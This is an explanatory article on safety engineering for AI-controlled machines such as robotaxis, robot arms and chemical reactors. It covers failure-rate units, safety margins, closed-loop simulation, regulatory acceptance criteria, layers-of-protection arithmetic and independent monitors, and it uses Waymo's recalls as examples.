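# Safety margins and simulation-based testing for AI systems that control physical machines

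## Basic terms of failure, margin and simulation

Safety engineering for AI-controlled machines deals with software that moves physical things such as cars, robot arms, pumps and valves. Such a machine can injure someone before a person can step in, so its makers must decide in advance how often it may fail, how much room to leave for error, and what evidence would show that it fails rarely enough. Much of the vocabulary comes from the process industries, where engineers wrote down the rules that a control system followed. AI adds *learned components*, parts of the software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Much of the difficulty in the subject arises because engineers cannot read through such a component and tell what it will do in, for example, fog.

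### Three machines

A driverless taxi runs on an *automated driving system* (ADS), the hardware and software that do the whole driving task. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, has recalled its system several times since December 2025, and the filings are a good public record of how such a car fails. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the driverless fleet at 4,488 vehicles. In November 2026 California barred those cars from its freeways because several had entered active construction zones, and Waymo then halted freeway driving across the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

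A robot arm that works beside people without a fence poses the same problem. Its control system uses camera images to estimate where the nearest hand or head is, and slows or stops the arm as that person gets closer. People come within the arm's reach many times an hour.

In a chemical plant, an AI controller adjusts the feed, heating and cooling of a reactor to get more product out of the same material. According to *Functional safety*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, process controls are normally designed to maximise production and not to prevent accidents, although their failure often leads to accidents. Plants therefore add separate safeguards, which engineers call *safety functions*. In a typical example from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar.

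### Hazards, failures and the unit of a rate

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm and *risk* as the probability of harm combined with its severity (Fowler, 2022, *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*). Bell, a former chair of the IEC's working group on functional safety, lists fires, explosions and moving parts among the hazards of machinery and plant. A hazard is present even when everything works, as with a car travelling at 40 mph.

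A *dangerous failure* is one that can lead to harm. A robot arm that keeps moving with a hand in its path has failed dangerously, whereas freezing because of a loose cable is a safe failure. Which failures count as safe depends on the machine, since a self-driving taxi that stops in a fast lane creates a new hazard.

Definitions of failure differ in a way that matters for AI. *Probability of failure on demand of safety instrumented function* (Iddir, 2015) reports that IEC 61508 counts any loss of the ability to perform a required function as a failure. The EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), tie failure to a fault, meaning an abnormal condition in hardware or software. Under that narrower definition, a driverless taxi that hits a pedestrian because its software classified her as a shadow has not failed,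 as long as every part ran as built. A useful failure rate has to include that collision, so for safety purposes a machine fails when it does not do what safety requires, whatever the reason.

The *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per unit of *exposure*, the amount of operation in which a failure could occur. Engineers measure exposure in miles, hours, demands (occasions on which a safety function has to act) or encounters with a given situation. A failure rate is meaningless without its unit. For example, the maker of a fleet of 1,000 taxis might promise "one failure in a million" without naming the unit. Each taxi covers 200 miles in ten hours of driving on 350 days a year, passes five pedestrians close to its path in every mile, and has to brake in an emergency once every 1,000 miles.

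| One failure in a million per... | Fleet exposure in a year | Expected failures in a year |
|---|---|---|
| encounter with a pedestrian | 350 million | 350 |
| mile | 70 million | 70 |
| hour | 3.5 million | 3.5 |
| demand for emergency braking | 70,000 | 0.07 (one in about 14 years) |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 5,000. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts US traffic at about 6.7 million police-reported crashes a year over 3.2 trillion miles, or 2.1 per million miles. If every failure in the table ended in such a crash, a fleet with one failure per million miles would crash about half as often as average US traffic. A fleet with one failure per million pedestrian encounters would crash five times per million miles, more than twice the average rate.

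IEC 61508 sets separate limits for functions that work continuously and functions that seldom have to act. At the second of its four grades of reliability (the safety integrity levels), a continuous function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, and a function that seldom acts must fail dangerously less than once in a hundred demands. With one demand a year, the second limit is one failure in a century, or about 876,000 hours, which is close to the first.

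A rate also holds only for the conditions behind it. The *operational design domain* of a machine is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its makers designed it. For a taxi that might be certain city streets in anything short of heavy snow, and for the chemical controller a range of feedstocks and temperatures. Naming the domain commits the maker to more than good behaviour inside it. According to guidance from the University of York, the developer must also show that the vehicle detects when the conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. Conditions can change in the middle of a trip: on 20 April 2026, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. (NHTSA is the US road safety regulator, which publishes the recall reports that manufacturers file.)

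### Hardware faults, design errors and misjudgements

Random hardware faults, such as a stuck valve or a dead sensor, come from wear and tear. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but the failure rate across many identical parts is steady enough to measure, and a spare can take over when one fails.

Design errors are present in a machine from the start or introduced by a later change. A British study of 34 control-system incidents in chemical plants and machinery, cited by the IEC, traced 44% to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, 6% to installation, and 20% to changes after commissioning. The percentages are rough because there were so few incidents, but in about two thirds of them the mistake was present when the equipment entered service. Ordinary software bugs are also design errors. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a paper on diagnosing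 faults in autonomous heavy vehicles, cites a study by Garcia and colleagues that sorted 499 bugs in two open-source driving systems into 13 root causes. The bugs affected components from perception to control.

In a misjudgement, the sensors work and the code runs as written, but the learned component misreads the situation, for example by missing a cyclist or wrongly predicting where a van will go. Carmakers treat this as a subject of its own. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how the standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electronics, while ISO 21448 covers the limits of a system that is working normally. ISO (2022) calls those limits "functional insufficiencies" and includes gaps in the specification among them, so the line between them and design errors is not sharp.

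Waymo's school-bus recall is an example of such a failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that an August 2025 software release changed how its cars predict the behaviour of other road users. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then computed that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the school bus's lights were still flashing. The sensors "remained fully functional" throughout. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo does not state in the filing whether a trained model made the faulty prediction, and public recall reports seldom give that much detail.

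Real cases also have mixed causes. Waymo cars drove into closed freeway construction zones thirteen times in April and May 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company explains that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards (a design error) "and/or" failed to recognise the zone (a misjudgement).

Misjudgement is the main worry for machines that rely on learned components. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) ranks hardware errors below all other sources of error, including a badly trained perception network, because existing standards already limit hardware faults, and trained networks tolerate many of them. A learned component, however, gives some wrong outputs even when it performs as well as its developers expected, and open roads keep producing situations that the training data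 lacked.

Every car with the same software also tends to make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas a worn part affects only one car. Waymo reported that all 3,067 cars in its school-bus recall had the defect. A spare copy of the same network would not have helped, because it would have had the same defect.

Older methods of sorting components by risk can miss critical perception errors. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies to show such errors in components from the lowest safety class, where the carmaker needs only ordinary quality management.

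This ranking is based more on reasoning than on failure counts. Waymo's five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 all concern how the cars handled a situation rather than a broken part, but recalls are a skewed sample. They deal with defects that many vehicles share, so they leave out a sensor that fails on one car and goes to the workshop.

### What a margin absorbs

A *safety margin* is extra distance or time, or a reduction in speed or force, that designers build in to allow for error and uncertainty. Suppose a self-driving taxi travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) is due to stop five metres short of a pedestrian. If the software detects her 0.2 seconds late, the taxi travels 2.7 metres further than planned but still stops short of her. With a delay of half a second, it would travel 6.7 metres further and hit her.

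An error causes an accident only when it is larger than the margin, so the accident rate depends on how often errors that large occur. Suppose a person reaches towards the robot arm 20 times an hour, and the software's error in estimating the distance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm. With a margin of 10 cm, the software overestimates the distance by more than the margin once in 44 approaches, or about every two hours. With a margin of 20 cm, it does so once in about 32,000 approaches, or every 1,600 hours, so doubling the margin cuts the rate by a factor of about 700. At 25 cm, the interval is more than 170,000 hours.

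These figures assume that every error is a small measurement error. Suppose the software also makes a misjudgement once in 10,000 approaches and does not detect the person at all. At 20 approaches an hour, the arm with the 25 cm margin now fails about every 500 hours instead of every 170,000. Widening the margin to a metre does not help, because the arm keeps its distance only from people the software detects. A limit on speed or force that always applies would still help, and so would a sensor that does not depend on the same software. Much of the later arithmetic depends on how often these large errors happen, which is also the hardest thing to measure.

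### Replay, closed-loop simulation and machines in the loop

Large errors are rare, and waiting for them on the road puts people in danger, so developers look for them in simulation. The simplest method is replay, or *open-loop* testing, in which engineers run the software on a recording of real traffic and check its output. This works well for checking, say, whether a new version detects the cyclist in last month's footage, but badly once the software acts differently from the car that made the recording. If the new version brakes earlier, the van behind should brake too, but in the recording it drives on as before. Plant data have the same weakness, because a log records only how the reactor responded to last year's valve settings, and the AI controller may choose different ones.

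In *closed-loop simulation*, the machine's actions change what happens next. When the simulated van brakes or the simulated reactor warms up, the software has to deal with the result. Developers need this to test whether a margin holds, because a margin depends on how the machine and its surroundings react to each other over several seconds. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, points out that the two methods can identify different inputs as causes of failure.

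Engineers also choose how much of the real machine to include:

- With *software in the loop*, the driving code runs on ordinary computers against a simulated world. This is cheap, and many tests can run side by side.
- With *hardware in the loop*, the final electronics run the final software, wired up to simulated signals. Delays in the real computer now show up.
- With a *vehicle in the loop*, a real car drives on a test track or a test bed and reacts to virtual traffic, so that its brakes and steering are real.

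Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the names of these set-ups do not specify which parts of a given test are simulated. The abbreviation SIL is also ambiguous, since it stands for both software in the loop and safety integrity level. All these set-ups involve some approximation, and the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one is called the *reality gap*.

### The order of the work

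The work begins with setting an acceptable failure rate for the whole machine, in a stated unit. Engineers then divide this target between the learned component and its safeguards. The chemical controller, for example, may make more mistakes if the relief valve is reliable. The division shows how large an error each part must withstand, which determines the margins of distance, speed and force. Evidence that the machine meets its target then comes from simulation, test tracks and real operation. Someone uses that evidence to decide whether to release the machine, and monitoring in service checks whether the decision was right.

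A United Nations regulation on automated driving from June 2026 takes much the same approach. According to UN News (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, using virtual tools that meet strict credibility criteria. After deployment, the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting the vehicles' performance, and each vehicle must have a system that records safety-relevant data.

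## Choosing an acceptable failure rate for the whole machine

An *acceptance criterion* is the level of risk or performance that a machine must meet before anyone may use it. The acceptable risk cannot be zero. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that developers cannot foresee everything that happens on an open road, and that an overly cautious car would be of little use as transport. Makers and regulators therefore set a number, compare the machine with whoever did the job before, reduce the risk until reducing it further would cost far too much, or hold the machine to the standard of a competent and careful human. Most rules combine these approaches.

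### Fixed numbers for cars and aircraft

Engineers like an absolute figure because they can divide it among the parts of a machine and compare test results with it. In a footnote to the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, the European Commission suggests that 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, could serve as an "indicative" criterion for bringing such vehicles to market. It bases the figure on crash data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU.

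Most road statistics are given in deaths per kilometre, so comparing an hourly rate with them requires an average speed. At 50 km/h, one death per ten million hours is one per 500 million km, or two per billion km. The same hourly rate allows fewer deaths per kilometre at higher average speeds.

| Vehicle and average speed | Distance per death at 10⁻⁷ per hour | Deaths per billion km |
|---|---|---|
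| Shuttle bus, 20 km/h | 200 million km | 5 |
| City taxi, 32 km/h | 320 million km | 3.1 |
| Mixed traffic, 50 km/h | 500 million km | 2 |
| Motorway lorry, 80 km/h | 800 million km | 1.25 |

Human drivers do worse than two deaths per billion km. US traffic killed about 1.2 people per 100 million miles in 2024, or 7.5 per billion km, and the British rate is about 3. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026) counted 19,492 road deaths in the EU in 2025, or about 5 per billion km if EU traffic comes to roughly 4 trillion vehicle-km a year. These comparisons are loose because national totals include motorcyclists, whom robotaxis don't replace, and count a death in a two-car crash once, whereas it would appear in the records of both cars.

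The fleet of 1,000 taxis in the previous section drives 3.5 million hours and 70 million miles a year. The EU figure would allow this fleet about one death every three years. At the average US rate, the fleet would be involved in a death about every 14 months.

Manufacturers do not have to use this figure. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the Commission's research centre, gives it only as an example. A manufacturer may instead count deaths per km or per trip, or use injuries, collisions or the energy of impact, as long as it can show that the vehicle is no more dangerous than similar services in the same conditions.

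Aviation's best-known figure is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people. This figure applies to a single way of failing, not to the whole aircraft, so it can't be compared directly with the EU's figure for cars, which is a hundred times higher. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency gives the derivation in its guidance AMC 25.1309. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators concluded that the systems of a new design should together cause no more than one such accident in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potential failure conditions that would be catastrophic, and gave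 each an equal share of that limit, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The total for an aircraft's systems is thus 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same number as in the EU footnote. But the aircraft figure counts only accidents caused by the equipment, each of which may kill hundreds of people, while the EU figure counts individual deaths, whatever the cause of the crash. Anyone who proposes 10⁻⁹ for a self-driving car therefore has to specify what it covers. If it covered every fatal crash, the taxi fleet could have only one every 286 years.

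Aviation authorities control software errors through rules on how companies develop and check the software, and do not ask for a probability of such errors. The 10⁻⁹ figure has therefore never measured how often software misjudges a situation.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law relies less on a target number. Since a 1949 court case about a collapsed mine roadway, employers have had to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Engineers call the resulting level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set limits on this duty in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally intolerable whatever it costs to reduce. Below about 1 in a million, HSE does not usually ask for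 further reductions.

Suppose that 20 people work near the chemical reactor, and that each has a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of dying because of it. An extra shutdown system would halve the risk and cost £50,000 over ten years. It would prevent 0.005 deaths (20 people × 10 years × 1 in 40,000). At £2 million per death prevented, the benefit is worth £10,000, so the system costs five times its benefit. HSE doesn't set a ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and the plant's operator and the inspector could reasonably disagree about whether five times is enough. If the system cost £15,000, the operator would have little excuse for not buying it.

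Under ALARP, a maker who has already met a numerical target must still reduce risk further where reasonably practicable. This is especially demanding for software, because once someone has written and tested a correction, copying it to 1,000 taxis costs almost nothing. But ALARP doesn't produce a rate that a test could confirm, so standards often combine it with a limit. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, note that such schemes often include a band of risk that is acceptable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

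### What makes a risk unreasonable

Car engineers usually define safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers the limits of a working system. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) states that ISO 26262 contains no explicit figure for what is reasonable. Engineers grade each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver or others could control it. The grade determines which safety measures they must take, but they do not have to calculate how much risk remains.

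This worked for driver assistance because a person could overrule the system, which made human driving ability the reference for acceptable risk. A driverless taxi has nobody to overrule it, so its maker has to state a reference explicitly.

Under the European Commission's rules, a risk is unreasonable if the overall level of risk is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. UN Regulation 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, is stricter because it makes the comparison with a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle. The Commission's definition does not contain that wording, although Nolte and colleagues attribute it to both texts.

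Elsewhere, the EU rules require a manufacturer setting its acceptance criteria to take into account crash data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art in technology, where such information exists. The baseline for the same taxi could therefore be an average driver, a good driver or the best available machine, and the Commission does not rank them.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the definition and the 10⁻⁷ footnote unchanged. It added a requirement that during automated parking, at speeds of up to 30 km/h, the car must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path. An absolute rule is more realistic here than on a main road because a car at such speeds can stop within a few metres.

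The manufacturer also chooses which service to compare against. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues suggest taxis for a robotaxi and lorries for an automated lorry that runs between depots. If no data exist on a comparable service, the manufacturer may use expert judgement instead, subject to the approval authority. This gives a lot of discretion to the party seeking approval. The choice is easier for a chemical plant, because the natural comparison is the old controller on the same reactor, and the operator already has its records.

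### The competent and careful driver

The UN's new rules on automated driving combine both ideas. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), their central principle is that the system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules contain no single numerical threshold. Instead, the manufacturer presents a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use. Countries can object to the regulation until the end of January 2027, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

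The manufacturer also has considerable freedom to define the careful driver. In draft wording for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the UN's vehicle experts treat this driver as a general concept that does not depend on the technology. Manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept, allowing for national differences. They may combine several approaches, and the experts presume none to be better. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives one purpose of the guidance as harmonising how manufacturers and authorities apply the rules, but two companies with equally good cars could still set themselves quite different targets.

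One approach is to model a reference driver. In UN Regulation 157, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If this driver would have avoided a crash, the automated car must avoid it too. Myers and Saigol see two drawbacks. The regulator has to write and verify a driving algorithm, and requiring cars to beat that algorithm in every situation could push developers into copying it.

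The other approach is to specify the behaviour directly, for instance the gap to leave or the crashes to avoid. Such requirements can exceed what any human could do. Under the EU rules, if another vehicle cuts in and the automated car is closing on it at 40 km/h, the car must avoid a collision whenever at least 1.18 seconds remain before impact. The Commission assumes that the car starts to brake after 0.1 seconds. A person who took one second to start braking, and then braked just as hard, would need about 2.1 seconds.

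The careful-driver standard is morally appealing because it matches what the law expects of people and excludes drunk and reckless driving from the comparison. Its main weakness is the lack of data. Crash databases do not separate competent and careful drivers from the rest, as Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues acknowledge, and fatal crashes are especially unrepresentative of such drivers. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that manufacturers compensate with a more ambitious threshold, but do not say how much more ambitious.

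### Is better than average good enough?

The argument for comparing automated cars with the average human driver is that if the cars replace human driving mile for mile and kill fewer people per mile, fewer people die. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that beating the average is not enough, including in the book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022).

One of his objections is that the average includes drunk drivers. About 30% of US road deaths occur in crashes with a drunk driver. If drunk drivers cover 1% of all miles (an assumption, since nobody measures this well), the death rate per mile for everyone else is about 71% of the average. A car 10% better than the average would then kill 27% more people per mile than sober drivers do. A sober passenger who switches from driving to such a taxi is worse off, and so is someone who used to take the bus. The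 average also includes old cars without automatic braking, but a new automated car competes with new human-driven ones.

A fall in total deaths can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 60 in cars and 40 walking or cycling. Automated cars reduce deaths in cars to 25 but raise deaths among pedestrians and cyclists to 50. The total falls by a quarter, but the risk to pedestrians and cyclists, who never chose to ride in an automated car, rises by a quarter. The European Commission forbids makers to rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those inside it, but that rule governs how the car acts in an emergency and does not limit how a year's deaths are distributed.

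Koopman's remaining objection is that a fleet with shared software can repeat one kind of failure every day and still have a good average. US law already treats such patterns separately. Waymo had to recall its cars over the school-bus defect, although its overall crash rate compares well with that of human drivers. Koopman and the lawyer William Widen have argued more generally that safety must mean more than low net harm. Nolte and colleagues reply that existing definitions of risk leave room for wider concerns if harm includes more than physical injury. The two sides disagree mostly about words, since both want makers to consider more than total harm.

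The EU rules partly meet these objections. According to an addendum on testing in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), the manufacturer must show that the vehicle does not increase risk overall or in any safety-relevant *scenario* (a description of a situation and how it unfolds, used as a test case). An excellent record on main roads could not make up for a car being worse than human drivers near school buses.

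Myers and Saigol propose a cap instead of a comparison. For each level of severity, the regulator sets a maximum rate λ, and no type of scenario may cause harm at least that severe more often than λ per hour of use. If a scenario occurs *e* times an hour, the probability *p* of such harm in one encounter must satisfy

*e* × *p* ≤ λ

If the cap is 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour and a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every ten hours, the car may kill the pedestrian in at most one in ten million such encounters.

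The cap is easy to apply, but it permits high failure rates in rare situations. If the taxi meets a wheelchair user in the road once in 100,000 hours, the cap allows one death per thousand encounters. The taxi would pass even if human drivers did a hundred times better. The EU's comparison would detect this shortfall, but only if someone had defined the scenario and knew how often human drivers fail in it.

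The hard part of either scheme is deciding how finely to divide the scenarios. "A pedestrian crosses the road" covers adults and children, by day and by night, so a car that does worse with children could still pass because it does well with adults. Giving each combination its own scenario soon leaves too little data on human drivers for each one. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues note that crash data are already difficult to break down to match one vehicle's operating conditions, and that databases record severity in different ways.

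### The cost of waiting

Stricter targets take longer to reach, and human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, modelled this trade-off in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared US road deaths if automated cars were allowed once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with deaths if the cars were held back until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios they considered, and in some the difference reached hundreds of thousands of lives over thirty years.

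A much simpler calculation shows the mechanism. Suppose that human driving would kill 40,000 people a year, and that automated cars take over another 3% of traffic each year. They start out 10% safer than average and improve by eight percentage points a year. They save 120 lives in the first year. In the tenth year, they carry 30% of traffic, are 82% safer and save 9,840 lives. The ten-year total is about 38,000 lives, and waiting until the cars are 90% safer would lose all of them.

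But if the cars stayed at 10%, the total would be only 6,600. More than four fifths of the benefit comes from the later improvement, so the effect of waiting depends heavily on what causes that improvement. If cars improve mainly by driving among the public, waiting gives up much of the benefit. If makers could learn nearly as much from simulation and from test fleets with a human at the wheel, waiting a year or two would give up far less. A run of widely reported deaths might also turn the public against the cars and delay the later, larger benefit. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues allow for the public's low tolerance of automated-vehicle crashes, and suggest tightening the acceptance criteria over time. A regulator could then admit cars at a modest level of safety without accepting that level permanently.

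RAND's argument against demanding near-perfection is strong, but it does not answer Koopman, because it counts deaths without regard to who dies. A regulator can accept a 10% overall improvement and still reject a car that kills more pedestrians. RAND also treats the 10% as known. If the cars were actually 10% more dangerous than average, the rollout in the example would cause 120 extra deaths in its first year. For the fleet of 1,000 taxis, the same error would cause about one extra death in twelve years, which nobody could detect from the fleet's own record of deaths.

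## Dividing the target between the AI and its safeguards

A target for the whole machine is of little use to an engineer choosing a valve. The process industries turn it into requirements for individual parts by starting from the accident and working back through everything that could prevent it. Suppose a chemical company wants no worker to have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying in a process accident, and ten accidents could kill the same worker. If the company divides the risk equally, each accident can have a frequency of at most 10⁻⁵ a year (once in 100,000 years). One of the ten is a burst reactor, which could happen if the AI controller overheats it.

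### Layers of protection

The usual calculation, *layers of protection analysis*, multiplies the frequency of the initial problem by the probability that each safeguard fails. Say the AI controller drives the reactor out of its limits twice a year. An alarm sounds, and the operators fail to put things right 1 time in 10. An automatic shutdown function then cuts the feed and turns the cooling to full. If that fails too, a relief valve should open, but 1 time in 100 it does not. If *P* is the probability that the shutdown function fails, the company needs

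2 × 1/10 × *P* × 1/100 ≤ 10⁻⁵ a year

which gives *P* ≤ 0.005. The shutdown function may fail at most 1 time in 200.

The safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508 set limits for such functions. Each range in the table includes its lower limit but not its upper limit.

| SIL | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Hourly upper limit as an interval |
|---|---|---|---|
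| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |

The per-demand limits apply to functions that have to act no more than once a year, and the hourly limits apply to functions that act more often or continuously. In the example, the operators handle most excursions, so the shutdown function has to act only about once in five years, and its allowed failure rate of 1 in 200 demands puts it in SIL 2. Specifying only SIL 2 would be too coarse, because a function that fails 1 time in 110 also meets that level but would let the reactor burst nearly twice as often as the company allows.

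The 1 in 200 target covers the whole chain from sensor to valve. An engineer might allow 0.002 for the temperature sensor, 0.0005 for the electronics and 0.0025 for the valve that cuts the feed. A valve can stick without anyone noticing until the next test, so its probability of failure is roughly its failure rate multiplied by half the interval between tests. If it sticks once in 100 years and technicians test it every six months, that probability is 0.01 × 0.5 ÷ 2, or 0.0025. With yearly tests it would be 0.005, and the valve alone would use up the whole allowance.

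None of these sums include design errors. IEC 61508 deals with those through rules on specification, review and testing, which get stricter with each level.

### When two layers share a sensor

Multiplying the probabilities works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the shutdown function read the same temperature sensor. When the sensor sticks at a low reading, the alarm stays silent, the shutdown function does nothing, and only the relief valve is left. The two layers fail together about 1 time in 430 instead of 1 in 2,000. The reactor bursts 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, nearly five times the tolerable frequency, although each safeguard on its own is as reliable as before.

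The company could give the alarm its own sensor. It could also leave the alarm out of the calculation, but then the shutdown function must fail no more than 1 time in 2,000, which requires SIL 3.

The risk is higher still if the AI controller also reads that sensor. A sensor that meets the 0.002 allowance with six-monthly tests sticks about once in 125 years. If it sticks low, the controller heats a reactor that is already hot, and the same fault disables the alarm and the shutdown function. That sequence alone gives 1/125 × 1/100, or 8 × 10⁻⁵ bursts a year.

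### The AI's share of the risk

The burst rate depends on the controller's two excursions a year as much as on the valve. If a software update raised them to 20, the reactor would burst ten times as often, even if the safeguards were as reliable as before. If a better controller cut them to one every two years, the shutdown function could fail 1 time in 50 and still meet the target, so a SIL 1 function would be enough.

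If a plant manager relies on the AI's good record to justify a cheaper shutdown function, that record becomes a safety claim that somebody has to prove. Under IEC 61508, the owner of an ordinary controller may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless the controller itself meets the standard. A learned controller may also exceed the limits in new ways, for example by opening two feeds at once. If nobody sized the relief valve for that, its 1 in 100 chance of failing no longer holds.

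ISO and IEC propose four usage levels for such cases in technical report TR 5469, available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). At level A, the AI works inside a safety-related system, and at level B engineers use it only to develop one. At level C, which includes the reactor controller, the AI has no part in the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, the AI is separated enough from the safety function that it cannot affect it. Under this scheme, only a level D system may keep learning in service. A reactor controller that retrains itself every night would therefore need much stronger separation than one whose training ended before delivery.

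### Why learned components seldom get a high level

The rules for conventional safety software assume that someone writes down what the program must do, traces each requirement to the code, and tests the branches. A neural network has no branches that match requirements, and its training data largely serve as its specification. According to TR 5469, the mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. Ordinary code, including the libraries that run a network, can meet the existing standards. For some learned models, extra methods of testing and design can make up for what the standards lack. For others, ISO and IEC knew of no adequate methods when they published the report. They expect deep-learning models to fall into one of the last two groups.

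The failure limits are also hard to meet. The robot arm's camera software has to detect a person about 20 times an hour, so the hourly limits apply. If it misses one person in 1,000, it fails 0.02 times an hour, which is 2,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. For SIL 2, it would have to miss fewer than one person in 20 million. Developers can estimate a network's error rate statistically, but this gives them a confidence interval rather than a hard upper bound, and the interval is valid only if the test data resemble the conditions in use.

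### Monitors and backup controllers

Builders therefore usually keep the learned component out of the safety function and add a simpler *monitor* that checks the AI's commands or the state of the machine. When the check fails, a backup controller takes over or the machine shuts down. The reactor's shutdown function already works this way, comparing a temperature with a limit regardless of how the AI chose its valve settings. The AI can be as complicated as its developers like, provided that the monitor is independent of it and detects trouble in time, and that the machine can still reach a safe state.

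An independent monitor has its own sensors, electronics and power, for the reasons illustrated by the shared-sensor example. If the monitor is itself a learned component, its builder also has to show that it does not make the same mistakes as the AI.

The other two conditions depend on how the machine's physical state changes over time. Suppose a reactor becomes dangerous at 200 °C, the monitor trips at 180 °C, and the temperature keeps rising for 5.5 minutes while the valves move and the cooling takes effect. If the temperature is rising by 2 °C a minute, it peaks at 191 °C. If the AI has increased the feed and the temperature is rising by 4 °C a minute, it reaches 202 °C. In the second case the monitor worked as built, but when it tripped, the reactor could no longer be brought to a safe state in time.

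A fixed limit on temperature is thus the wrong check, and so is a fixed limit on each valve setting, because the reactor responds to a command only after a delay. TR 5469 recommends methods from control theory, among them *barrier functions*, which allow less movement towards a limit the closer the machine is to it. A simple version for the reactor is

rate of rise ≤ *k* × (200 °C − *T*)

where *T* is the temperature. With *k* at 0.1 per minute, the reactor may warm by 2 °C a minute at 180 °C, by 1 °C a minute at 190 °C, and not at all at 200 °C. If the monitor trips as soon as the reactor exceeds the permitted rate, and the rise stays constant over the 5.5 minutes, the temperature covers 55% of the remaining distance. A runaway reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, so a real plant would need a smaller *k*.

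If tight limits let an AI do only what a cautious rule allows, it will end up behaving like the rule, and the owner will have paid for a learned controller that produces the same output as the old one.

### Data-centre cooling

Google has used an AI to run the cooling in its data centres under such limits. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind began in 2016 with a system that only recommended settings to staff. By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly. CFOtech, quoting the companies' announcement, reported that the system read thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the actions predicted to use the least energy while satisfying safety constraints. The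 local control system then checked the chosen actions before carrying them out.

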